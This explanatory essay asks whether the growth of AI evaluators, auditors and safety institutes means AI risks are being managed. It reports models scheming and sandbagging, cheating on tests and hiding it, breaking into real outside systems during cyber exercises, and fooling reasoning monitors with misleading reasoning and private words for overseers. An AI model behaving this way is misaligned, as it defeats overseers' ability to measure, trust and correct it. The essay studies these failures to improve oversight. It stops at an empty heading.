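# Does the growth of AI auditing and safety institutions show that AI risks are being managed?

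## What the institutions are and what it would mean for risk to be managed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and by extension the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Since about 2023, companies, governments and charities have built institutions whose stated job is to find and limit these systems' dangers. The question is whether the growth of those institutions shows that anyone is managing the risks in time.

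A reasonable person could answer yes. Ten years ago almost none of these bodies existed. In September 2026 executives of six companies signed a White House document in which, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they promised to monitor what their systems can do and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. If AI is getting inspectors before a disaster, that looks like an improvement on other industries, which usually moved later. Brundage and colleagues recount that the United States required approval of drugs before sale only after a 1937 medicine, sulfanilamide, had killed more than 100 people, and that it tightened aviation rules sharply after crashes such as the one over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

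Aviation also shows that having safety institutions does not guarantee that risks are managed. The industry had design approval, mandatory incident reporting and decades of experience when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Brundage and colleagues trace those crashes to a system that let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

### The institutions and when they appeared

Evaluators are outside organizations, many of them small nonprofits, that test AI models. They include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Auditors examine the company as well as the model, and there are still very few of them. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. AI companies have their own safety teams, which test models before release, and some have boards or committees with a say in whether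 to release them. Standards bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describe what a sound test or process looks like. Disclosure rules, such as California's SB 53 of 2025, require developers to publish information about how they handle risk.

The early steps were mostly promises. In 2018 Google published its AI Principles and OpenAI its Charter, but neither gave outsiders any right to check whether the company kept its promises. A law Congress passed in 2020 led NIST to publish a voluntary AI risk framework in January 2023. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had already quickened the pace. METR, which began as a project inside another nonprofit, became independent in 2023. That September, Anthropic published a safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards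 the company promises to have in place. OpenAI published its own in December.

Governments appointed leaders for their AI safety bodies at about the same time. Britain chose one for its frontier-model taskforce, the forerunner of its AI Safety Institute, in June 2023. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* dates the equivalent appointments to February 2024 for the United States and Japan, May for the European Union's AI Office and July for a French evaluation center. Of the six bodies it compares, only the EU office has regulatory powers.

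The institutes' names are a poor guide to their work. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats as a turn away from safety. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The center had already dropped "Safety" from its name when it announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported in June.

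Audit institutions came last. In January 2026 Miles Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that argues for audits and works on standards for them but does not intend to carry any out (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). In September Anthropic announced that the first embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like that of employees, would come from the consulting firm Accenture. In October President Trump created a White House "Super Intelligence Force" and gave it 120 days to recommend a federal response, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. On October 16 NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their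 controls during training or testing.

### Evaluation, audit and assurance

A car buyer relies on all three of these without needing the words. In a crash test, a laboratory drives a car into a barrier at a fixed speed and measures what happens to the dummies. That is an evaluation: a test of what a system can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, for measurements of companies as well.)

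An audit of an AI company is an outside party's check of its claims, systems and practices against a standard, using non-public information. It is similar to an inspection of a car factory, where an outside inspector might use the company's private records to check whether the cars on the line have the same steel as the car that was tested, and whether anyone acted on complaints about the brakes.

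The test and the inspection may give the buyer assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence someone has checked, that a claim about the car's safety is true. Assurance comes in degrees, and a good test does not guarantee much of it. An excellent crash result is weak evidence about a car built later with cheaper steel, and an honest inspection is of limited use if the standard leaves out rollovers. AI is harder still to assure because the product keeps changing after the test. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to examine them again.

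By their definition, which requires deep access to non-public information, frontier AI auditing was not yet an established practice in December 2025. Outside assessment was a growing field, but most evaluators had the same access as any customer. The closest they could find to an audit was work such as METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which they place on the lowest of four proposed grades of assurance.

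### A standard for managed risk

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It takes its definition of risk management from ISO 31000, the international standard on the subject: "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". A company can meet that definition while a particular risk stays out of control, because the definition covers activities and not their results.

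Whether a risk is managed is therefore a stricter question. It is managed when people have identified it, measured it and reduced it to a level that someone accountable has accepted; when someone independent has checked that work; and when someone watches the risk as it changes and acts on it before harm occurs. Each part has a close relative in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which sorts its provisions under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. (NIST is now revising the framework.)

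| Condition | Nearest NIST provision | For a model that can find flaws in software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identified | Map 5.1: likelihood and size of each impact, in writing | The developer lists break-ins at hospitals as a possible harm and estimates how likely they are |
| Measured | Measure 1.1 and 2.6: methods for the most significant risks first; regular safety tests | Testers find out how far the model gets in a realistic network, with and without safeguards |
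| Reduced to an accepted level | Measure 2.6 and Govern 2.3: remaining risk within tolerance; executives responsible | Filters and access limits bring the danger below a ceiling that a named executive has signed |
| Checked independently | Measure 1.3: reviewers who did not build the system | An outside team repeats the key tests and reads the records |
| Watched | Measure 3.1: tracking of known, unanticipated and emerging risks | The developer tests again after each update and looks for misuse among real users |
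| Acted on before harm | Manage 2.4 and 4.1: means and duties to switch a system off; response plans | Staff cut off access at the warning signs, before a break-in succeeds |

The third condition depends on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 requests for help with a cyberattack, 100 of every 10,000 requests get through. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much the model can help the attackers who get past the filter. If the next model is twice as useful to them, residual risk rises even though the filter works as well as before.

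NIST does not prescribe a tolerable level of risk. Where no law or established guideline sets one, it leaves organizations to define a reasonable level and makes their executives responsible for the decision. This can work when the organization bears most of the loss. But people whose hospital goes offline never agreed to the company's limit, so a finding that the company stayed within it is weaker than a finding that the limit was sensible. NIST does say that development and deployment should stop where severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risk is present, until the risk is sufficiently controlled, but this is also voluntary.

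The standard above is stricter about independence than its source. NIST accepts internal experts who were not front-line developers as an alternative to outside assessors. An internal reviewer may well be the best-informed person available, but still has the same employer as the people under review, and the public cannot tell whether that affected the review.

Measurement is the condition most likely to fail without anyone noticing. NIST notes that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use, and that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. A risk that nobody can measure should therefore be described as "not shown to be managed" rather than as "dangerous".

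The standard allows for some failures. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive because it wastes resources that the worst risks need. Neither a single accident nor a year without one proves whether a risk was managed. Near-misses are often more informative. The October 2026 practices, as described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An institution's response to a near-miss is a fair test of the sixth condition. However, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop warned that failures of AI agents may unfold faster than human responders can react.

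### Activity, capacity and effect

Growth in these institutions could show activity, capacity or effect. Activity is what institutions do, such as holding meetings, running tests, publishing reports and adding members. Capacity is what they could find or stop, given their people, access, time, methods and powers. Effect is how much they change the risk.

The consortium that NIST set up in 2024 to gather outside advice on measuring AI safety is a clear example of activity. FedScoop reported that it grew from about 200 members to about 280, while NIST published no record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. The growth is real, but the consortium could have achieved a good deal or nothing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* has since reported that one of its task groups gave feedback on the October document. That feedback is also activity, whereas an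 effect would be a developer changing how it contains its agents because of the advice.

SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model before its public release is an example of activity without much capacity. NPR found in SecureBio's disclosure that the two sides had agreed on five business days but SecureBio got four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A count of evaluations would give this one the same weight as a longer one.

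There is also some evidence that the institutions have an effect. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. Some of those flaws might otherwise have reached the public, but the companies' own staff might also have caught them, and there is no way to find out. Even a real effect can leave a risk unmanaged. If oversight halves the chance of harm from each system but the number of equally risky systems quadruples, the expected harm still doubles.

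### Four kinds of risk

All of this applies to one risk at a time. Brundage and colleagues divide the risks of frontier AI into four kinds:

- Misuse, where someone uses a system on purpose for a cyberattack, a weapon or a fraud.
- Unintended behavior, where the system does something that neither developer nor user wanted, from deleting critical files to resisting human control.
- Failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of user data.
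- Social harms that arise between people and systems, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

They checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog, and found that it missed only cases that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. The check is reassuring about harms that have already happened but provides little evidence about those without precedent. They also deliberately left some slower changes off the list, such as the loss of human skills as people hand over analytical work.

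Existing rules cover the four kinds of risk unevenly. In the same paper's comparison, the policies of leading companies fully cover information security and only partly cover the other three. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers misuse, unintended behavior and security, and partly covers social harms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two American state laws in the comparison, do not cover social harms. A developer could therefore protect its models well against theft and satisfy both state laws without anyone having measured how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers.

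## What safety research and model tests can establish

Companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they decide whether to release a model, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. They also conclude that current methods do not reliably measure what models can do or how they tend to behave. Testers use different methods for capability and behavior because a model that can write a computer virus might never do so unasked, while a model too weak to write one might keep trying.

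### Testing for a dangerous capability

A capability test starts from a threat. METR considered two threats from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. The model might automate AI research and speed up the arrival of more dangerous systems, or it might copy itself onto computers outside OpenAI's control and keep running there.

Testers can't safely try out either threat, so they build tasks that stand in for it. METR uses software tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its estimate for Codex-Max was 162 minutes, within a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

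Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A model that refuses the task, lacks the right tools or runs out of time will score below what a determined attacker could get from it. When METR tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version (without the usual guardrails), access to the model's unedited written reasoning, and a guide to setting up the software the model works in.

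Evaluators then compare the result with a threshold. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for a model's ability to improve AI systems. The last step, inferring how much risk there is, takes judgment. METR had already concluded that small improvements on an earlier model, GPT-5, were unlikely to create either danger. Codex-Max was on the existing trend, and METR saw no change in its design, training or tools that would alter the risk, so it judged the model a low-risk increment.

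This reasoning works best when the model is far below the threshold. If a model can manage only an afternoon's programming, even a large measurement error would not change the conclusion that it cannot run a research laboratory. Near the threshold, a test may neither establish a danger nor rule it out, but the result can still change what a company does. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

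A success in these tests is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a realistic test network without help, it has the capability. If it fails, testers know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and time they gave it. Someone may later find a better prompt, or the model may have performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. A failure is better evidence the harder the testers tried, so the four days SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model matter as much as the result.

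Success proves a capability only if the model actually did the task. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR could treat such attempts in three ways, and got three very different time horizons:

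| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

None of these ways to score an attempt in which the model cheated is clearly right. Counting it as a failure could understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model never did. Discarding it leaves METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest figure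 roughly level with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest at nearly seven working weeks.

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion assumes that the company's own numbers are reliable and that the model is not a sharp break from its predecessors. Both assumptions are reasonable, but detecting a sharp break is one of the main reasons to have an outside test.

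### Testing how a model behaves

A behavior test is meant to show how a model normally acts when left to itself, rather than its best performance. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* describes a large test of this kind that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, ran in 2025.

The researchers were worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. The models they tested, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, were not capable of full-blown scheming, so the researchers measured simpler "covert actions", such as lying, withholding information, deliberately breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. Across 26 test setups in more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions was 13.0% for o3 and 8.7% for o4-mini.

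These percentages are rates in situations that researchers designed to see whether a model would deceive, and most users never create such situations. Estimating the number of deceptions in real use from the 13% rate would require knowing how often similar situations come up, which the test doesn't measure. The rate is more useful for comparing a model before and after a change.

OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 and o4-mini to consult a written set of rules, including one against covert actions, and then tested them in situations well outside the training material. Covert actions fell to 0.4% for o3 and 0.3% for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction for each.

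### How much a clean record proves

Suppose further training had brought the count to zero. How much would that prove?

Let *p* be the chance that the model fails in any one trial, and assume the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

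With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that result is consistent with anywhere from zero to 10,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to an average of one failure a day, testers would need 30 million clean trials, and they would have to repeat them after any update that might change the behavior.

Ten thousand failures a day is probably tolerable if the failures are rude replies, but it is not tolerable if they are deleted hospital records. Testing by counting failures is therefore weakest for rare and very serious harms, the harms that the new institutions most want to prevent.

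The assumption of independence is also optimistic. Testers often run each scenario many times. If 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios with 100 runs each, and the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the evidence is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the bound is about 10%. Attackers also break the assumption, because they search for failures instead of encountering them at random, and a phrasing that works once can work for everyone who copies it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simple rephrasing, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense, got around a model's safety training.

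Real use also differs from the tests. If 1% of those 10 million daily uses are of a kind that nobody tested, and the model fails in one of every hundred of them, it fails 1,000 times a day. No number of successful trials on the other 99% will reveal those failures.

Benchmark scores can fail to show that a model has become less reliable. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models. Results can also differ when models work in groups. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective solutions than single agents did, but these solutions were less aligned with what people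 intended.

After four incidents in which its models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. In particular, it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real or simulated and had no solution within the permitted systems. It has since added one. This will help with similar situations, but Anthropic expects that other gaps remain and calls the design of tests that represent real deployment an open research problem.

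### When the model recognizes the test

All of the statistics above rest on the assumption that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. If a model could always tell when it was being tested, 3,000 trials without a failure would put a bound only on its failure rate during tests.

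Test awareness affected the results of the 2025 anti-scheming study. The models often speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and the training made such remarks more explicit. When the researchers edited the reasoning, covert actions increased if they removed signs of test awareness and decreased if they added them. Some of the fall in o3's rate of covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% may therefore reflect awareness of being tested rather than better behavior. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would survive in ordinary use, so it would be a mistake either to dismiss the result or to quote 0.4% as o3's rate of deception outside tests.

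Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond those two models and that kind of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six models with openly available weights. The researchers trained simple classifiers to distinguish test situations from others using only a model's internal activity. For every model, the best classifier scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The researchers had versions of one model family from each stage of training. In that family, the signal was present before any fine-tuning, grew when developers trained the model on example answers, and then stayed stable. A company therefore would not get rid of test recognition by dropping its safety training.

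An internal signal that a model is being tested doesn't necessarily change its behavior, and any change may go in either direction. A model may refuse a harmful request if it thinks the request tests its safety, but comply if it thinks the request tests its skill. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) therefore argues that testers should report which kind of test a model thinks it is in, since a single rate of awareness mixes cases with different consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, makes a similar point about safety claims based on benchmarks.

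Anthropic's tests after its incidents are a good example of awareness making behavior worse. Anthropic ran newer models in a simulated copy of the most serious incident. They took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for the model from the incident. In every harmful run, the newer models had first stated that their surroundings were simulated, this time correctly. Anthropic is cautious about concluding whether they would have held back on a real network.

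Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models think nobody is watching, NPR reported. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about how models behave outside the specific test setting. But he also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue goals beyond the task. These views are compatible because Mallen's reassurance is about current systems, while Selsam is mostly worried about the trend.

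### Benchmarks that measure something else

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so it is easy to run and its scores are easy to quote. Quoting a score as evidence of safety assumes that the benchmark measures safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Safetywashing*. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and extracted the single component that explained the most variation between models, about 71%. They used this component to rank the models by general capability, and compared that ranking with the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and a negative figure that the more capable models tended to score as less safe.

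| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with general capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Supervision of AI on tasks that are hard for people to check | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Agreement with human preferences | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −37.3% |
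| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the general ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the top four benchmarks in the table look very much like more tests of ability. A company could train a larger model, score higher on them, and present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing and note that it can be unintentional.

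The higher scores can still reflect a real benefit, since users are better off if larger models repeat fewer misconceptions. But that improvement would have come anyway as models became more capable, and the same increase in capability may make them more useful to an attacker. The benchmarks at the bottom of the table are harder to use for safetywashing, though Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good.

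The study is two years old and its models are long out of date. Its follow-ups suggest that the problem is broader than a confusion between safety and capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Another part of the BBQ bias test, its accuracy score, tracked tests of reasoning more closely than other tests of bias. This score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

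*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks for agents, AI systems that take actions with software tools. In one of these, R-Judge, a model must decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Because 52.7% of the R-Judge records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be correct 52.7% of the time, for an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

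Wang and colleagues also compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored as the safest on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it identified only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's score does not separate refusal from incompetence, so a weak model could look safe because it attempted a harmful task and failed. Wang and colleagues stress that the two benchmarks measure different behaviors and that their disagreement does not invalidate either one. It is a mistake to treat a single score as a measure of an agent's overall safety.

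Some benchmarks have the simpler problem that nearly every model passes them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HELM Safety, a suite that averages five benchmarks into one score. Almost every model passes almost every item on three of the five, where average pass rates are between 92% and 94%. Those three can still identify an unusually bad model, but they can hardly show that one good model is safer than another, or that this year's models are safer than last year's. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that part of the difficulty is that safety depends on who uses a system, for what purpose and in what setting, while a benchmark has to fix all of these in advance.

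### What research offers beyond testing

Safety researchers also try to change models, study their internal workings and monitor them as they work. Each approach could in principle make up for some weakness of testing.

Alignment training tries to make a model behave as people intend. In the standard method, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to produce answers that get high ratings. This works well enough that chatbots are usually polite and helpful. But people sometimes give high ratings to flattery or confident mistakes, and models learn to produce those too. The anti-scheming study gives some idea of how durable such training is. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a successor, then applied their safety training, which suppressed the goal without fully removing it. Certain prompts could bring it back. In another experiment,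 further training purely for performance undid some of the earlier improvement. The results of a behavior test therefore apply only to the version of the model that was tested.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could help with evaluation awareness because it does not depend on how the model behaves in front of testers. The classifiers that detect when a model recognizes a test are an example. But the field is far from being able to certify a model. Bengio and colleagues explain that a model spreads information across billions of adjustable numbers, and that the available techniques need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. When Anthropic applied interpretability to its worst incident, the results "weakly suggested" that the model's statements did not match its internal state. Such a result can supplement other evidence but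 wouldn't be enough on its own to justify releasing or withholding a model.

Monitoring written reasoning has been more useful so far. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they act, in what is known as a chain of thought, and people or other AI systems can check it for signs of trouble. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an effective way to spot flaws in reasoning but an unreliable one, since the text may leave out what drove the decision. They also warn that training a model to write harmless-looking reasoning can teach it to write misleading reasoning. The anti-scheming study found that models sometimes gave ordinary words private meanings, such as "watchers" for human overseers, which made their reasoning harder to interpret.

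After incidents involving its models, Anthropic first reported that the models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation, because their reasoning repeatedly said so. It later concluded that the reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. Anthropic also tested whether new monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the worst one, because they treated the claim that the surroundings were simulated as true.

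GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misconduct, and both OpenAI and METR could see this. METR finds that visibility mildly reassuring because it suggests that they would also detect something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It gives OpenAI credit for not training the model to tidy up its written reasoning. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. The logic seems right to me, but it means that neither a bad result nor a good one is very reassuring. METR's proposed solution is deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide.

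### Proposals for guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to replace sampling with proof. Engineers can already prove some properties of small programs, such as that the code never writes outside its assigned memory. A proof covers every case, including those that no tester thought of, so the 3/*n* problem no longer applies. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would extend this to advanced systems. This would require a mathematical description of the world the system acts in, a precise specification of the outcomes to avoid, and a proof that the system's actions stay within the specification.

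The main objection is that a proof applies only if its description of the world is accurate. In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, the model had no internet access according to the instructions, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A prior proof that a model without a connection can't damage outside systems would have been correct, but useless here because the model had a connection.

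A specification is also hard to write. It is easy to define "never writes outside its assigned memory" but hard to define "never helps anyone build a weapon", because the same paragraph on virology may help a doctor or an attacker. Bengio and colleagues find that current verification methods rely on assumptions and rarely match the performance of ordinary systems. They also find that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviors.

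Defenders of the approach can reply that narrow guarantees are still worth having. A proof that a piece of software correctly isolates a model would remove one source of error, though someone would still have to check that staff had installed the software properly. Such a proof seems more realistic in the near term than a proof that a general-purpose model is safe.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

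Alignment research takes many hours of skilled work, and companies hope that AI can do more of it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August.

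Chen and colleagues chose ten failures for which benchmarks already existed, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate evaluator. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' findings. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if the method failed to improve on even one of them. They rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents.

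For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers.

The comparison with humans is weaker than these figures suggest. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of that many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the method is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat this as a direct comparison. The difference in cost is more striking, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 an hour for a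 researcher. If the results hold up, companies can try many more fixes than before.

Chen and colleagues detected agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded those runs. In some, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, or secretly used benchmark data. The 2.4% doesn't include any cheating that the monitoring missed.

This is real progress in managing AI risks when the failure is known and has a good benchmark, and the hidden benchmark makes the result more credible than most claims of this kind. It adds much less for failures that nobody has learned to measure. The agents improve whatever the score rewards, so they inherit any defect in the benchmarks. The paper's title properly refers only to "well-characterized" failures, and Chen and colleagues contrast these with tasks where mistaken human judgment could let an automated researcher's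 errors through.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

No single test or technique is enough, so developers need a way to combine them. One way is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) traces the practice to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car manufacturing. The developer has to explain why the system is safe, and can't just point out that nobody has proved it dangerous.

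Suppose a company wants to let a model write code on its internal systems. It could argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, that it would not try, or that safeguards would stop it:

| Claim | Evidence | What could break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model could not cause serious harm even if it tried | Capability tests with results well below a threshold | Weak elicitation, sandbagging, or cheating that spoils the measurement |
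| The model would not try | Behavior tests, alignment training | Test recognition, or situations that nobody tested |
| Safeguards would stop it | Trials of monitors, access limits and isolation | A configuration error, or a monitor that accepts the model's own account |

Specialists call the possible breaks in a safety case "defeaters", and a good case lists them openly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked case that builds on an earlier one from Google DeepMind. Its list of defeaters comes from reviewing the earlier case, a group brainstorm and problems that came up during drafting, so it leaves out any that these steps missed. Many of the listed defeaters would be fatal to an argument that relied only on the model's inability to do harm. They weaken the worked case less because it depends mainly on safeguards,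 and its developers see good reason to remove the inability argument. This makes sense because models are improving, and the argument fails once a model becomes able to do the harm.

A safety case can also fail by wrongly assuming that its safeguards are independent. Suppose a model's attempt at sabotage would get past a monitor one time in a hundred, and past the isolation software equally often. If these failures are independent, the attempt would get past both one time in 10,000. If the same cause defeats both layers, the figure may be close to one in a hundred, and the second layer adds almost nothing. Anthropic's worst incident came close to this pattern, because the faulty reasoning that accompanied the model's harmful actions also misled the monitor that Anthropic tried out afterwards. A safety case that multiplies small probabilities therefore needs evidence that the failures are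 independent, which is much harder to collect than evidence about either layer alone.

Finally, no test can determine how small a risk must be to count as "acceptably safe". Developers currently decide that themselves, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to validate that decision before a model is released.

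## How an audit of an AI company works and how much confidence it gives

A safety case depends on many facts about the company. If a company argues that a monitor would stop a misbehaving model, someone has to check whether staff have switched the monitor on, which other models run without it, and who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Testing the model won't reveal these facts, but an audit can because it also covers the organization.

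Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the company behind it:

- The auditor may have examined the best-behaved system. A company usually has many at once, including unreleased versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.
- The settings may change. The same model can become riskier if staff loosen a filter or give it a new tool.
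- Safe parts may combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to harm when it works through a long chain of actions with software tools.
- Security may be strong in one place and weak in another. Filters on a public product don't matter to a thief who copies the model itself and runs it without them. At least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen.

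They therefore want auditors to examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions about safety, all together. Hardware matters because a company could be training or running a large model that outsiders know nothing about. Internal deployment, a company's use of its own systems before or without public release, can cause harm too. Decision records and interviews help an auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence, for instance by finding out whether the people who wrote a reassuring document were under pressure to meet a launch date.

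### The stages of an audit

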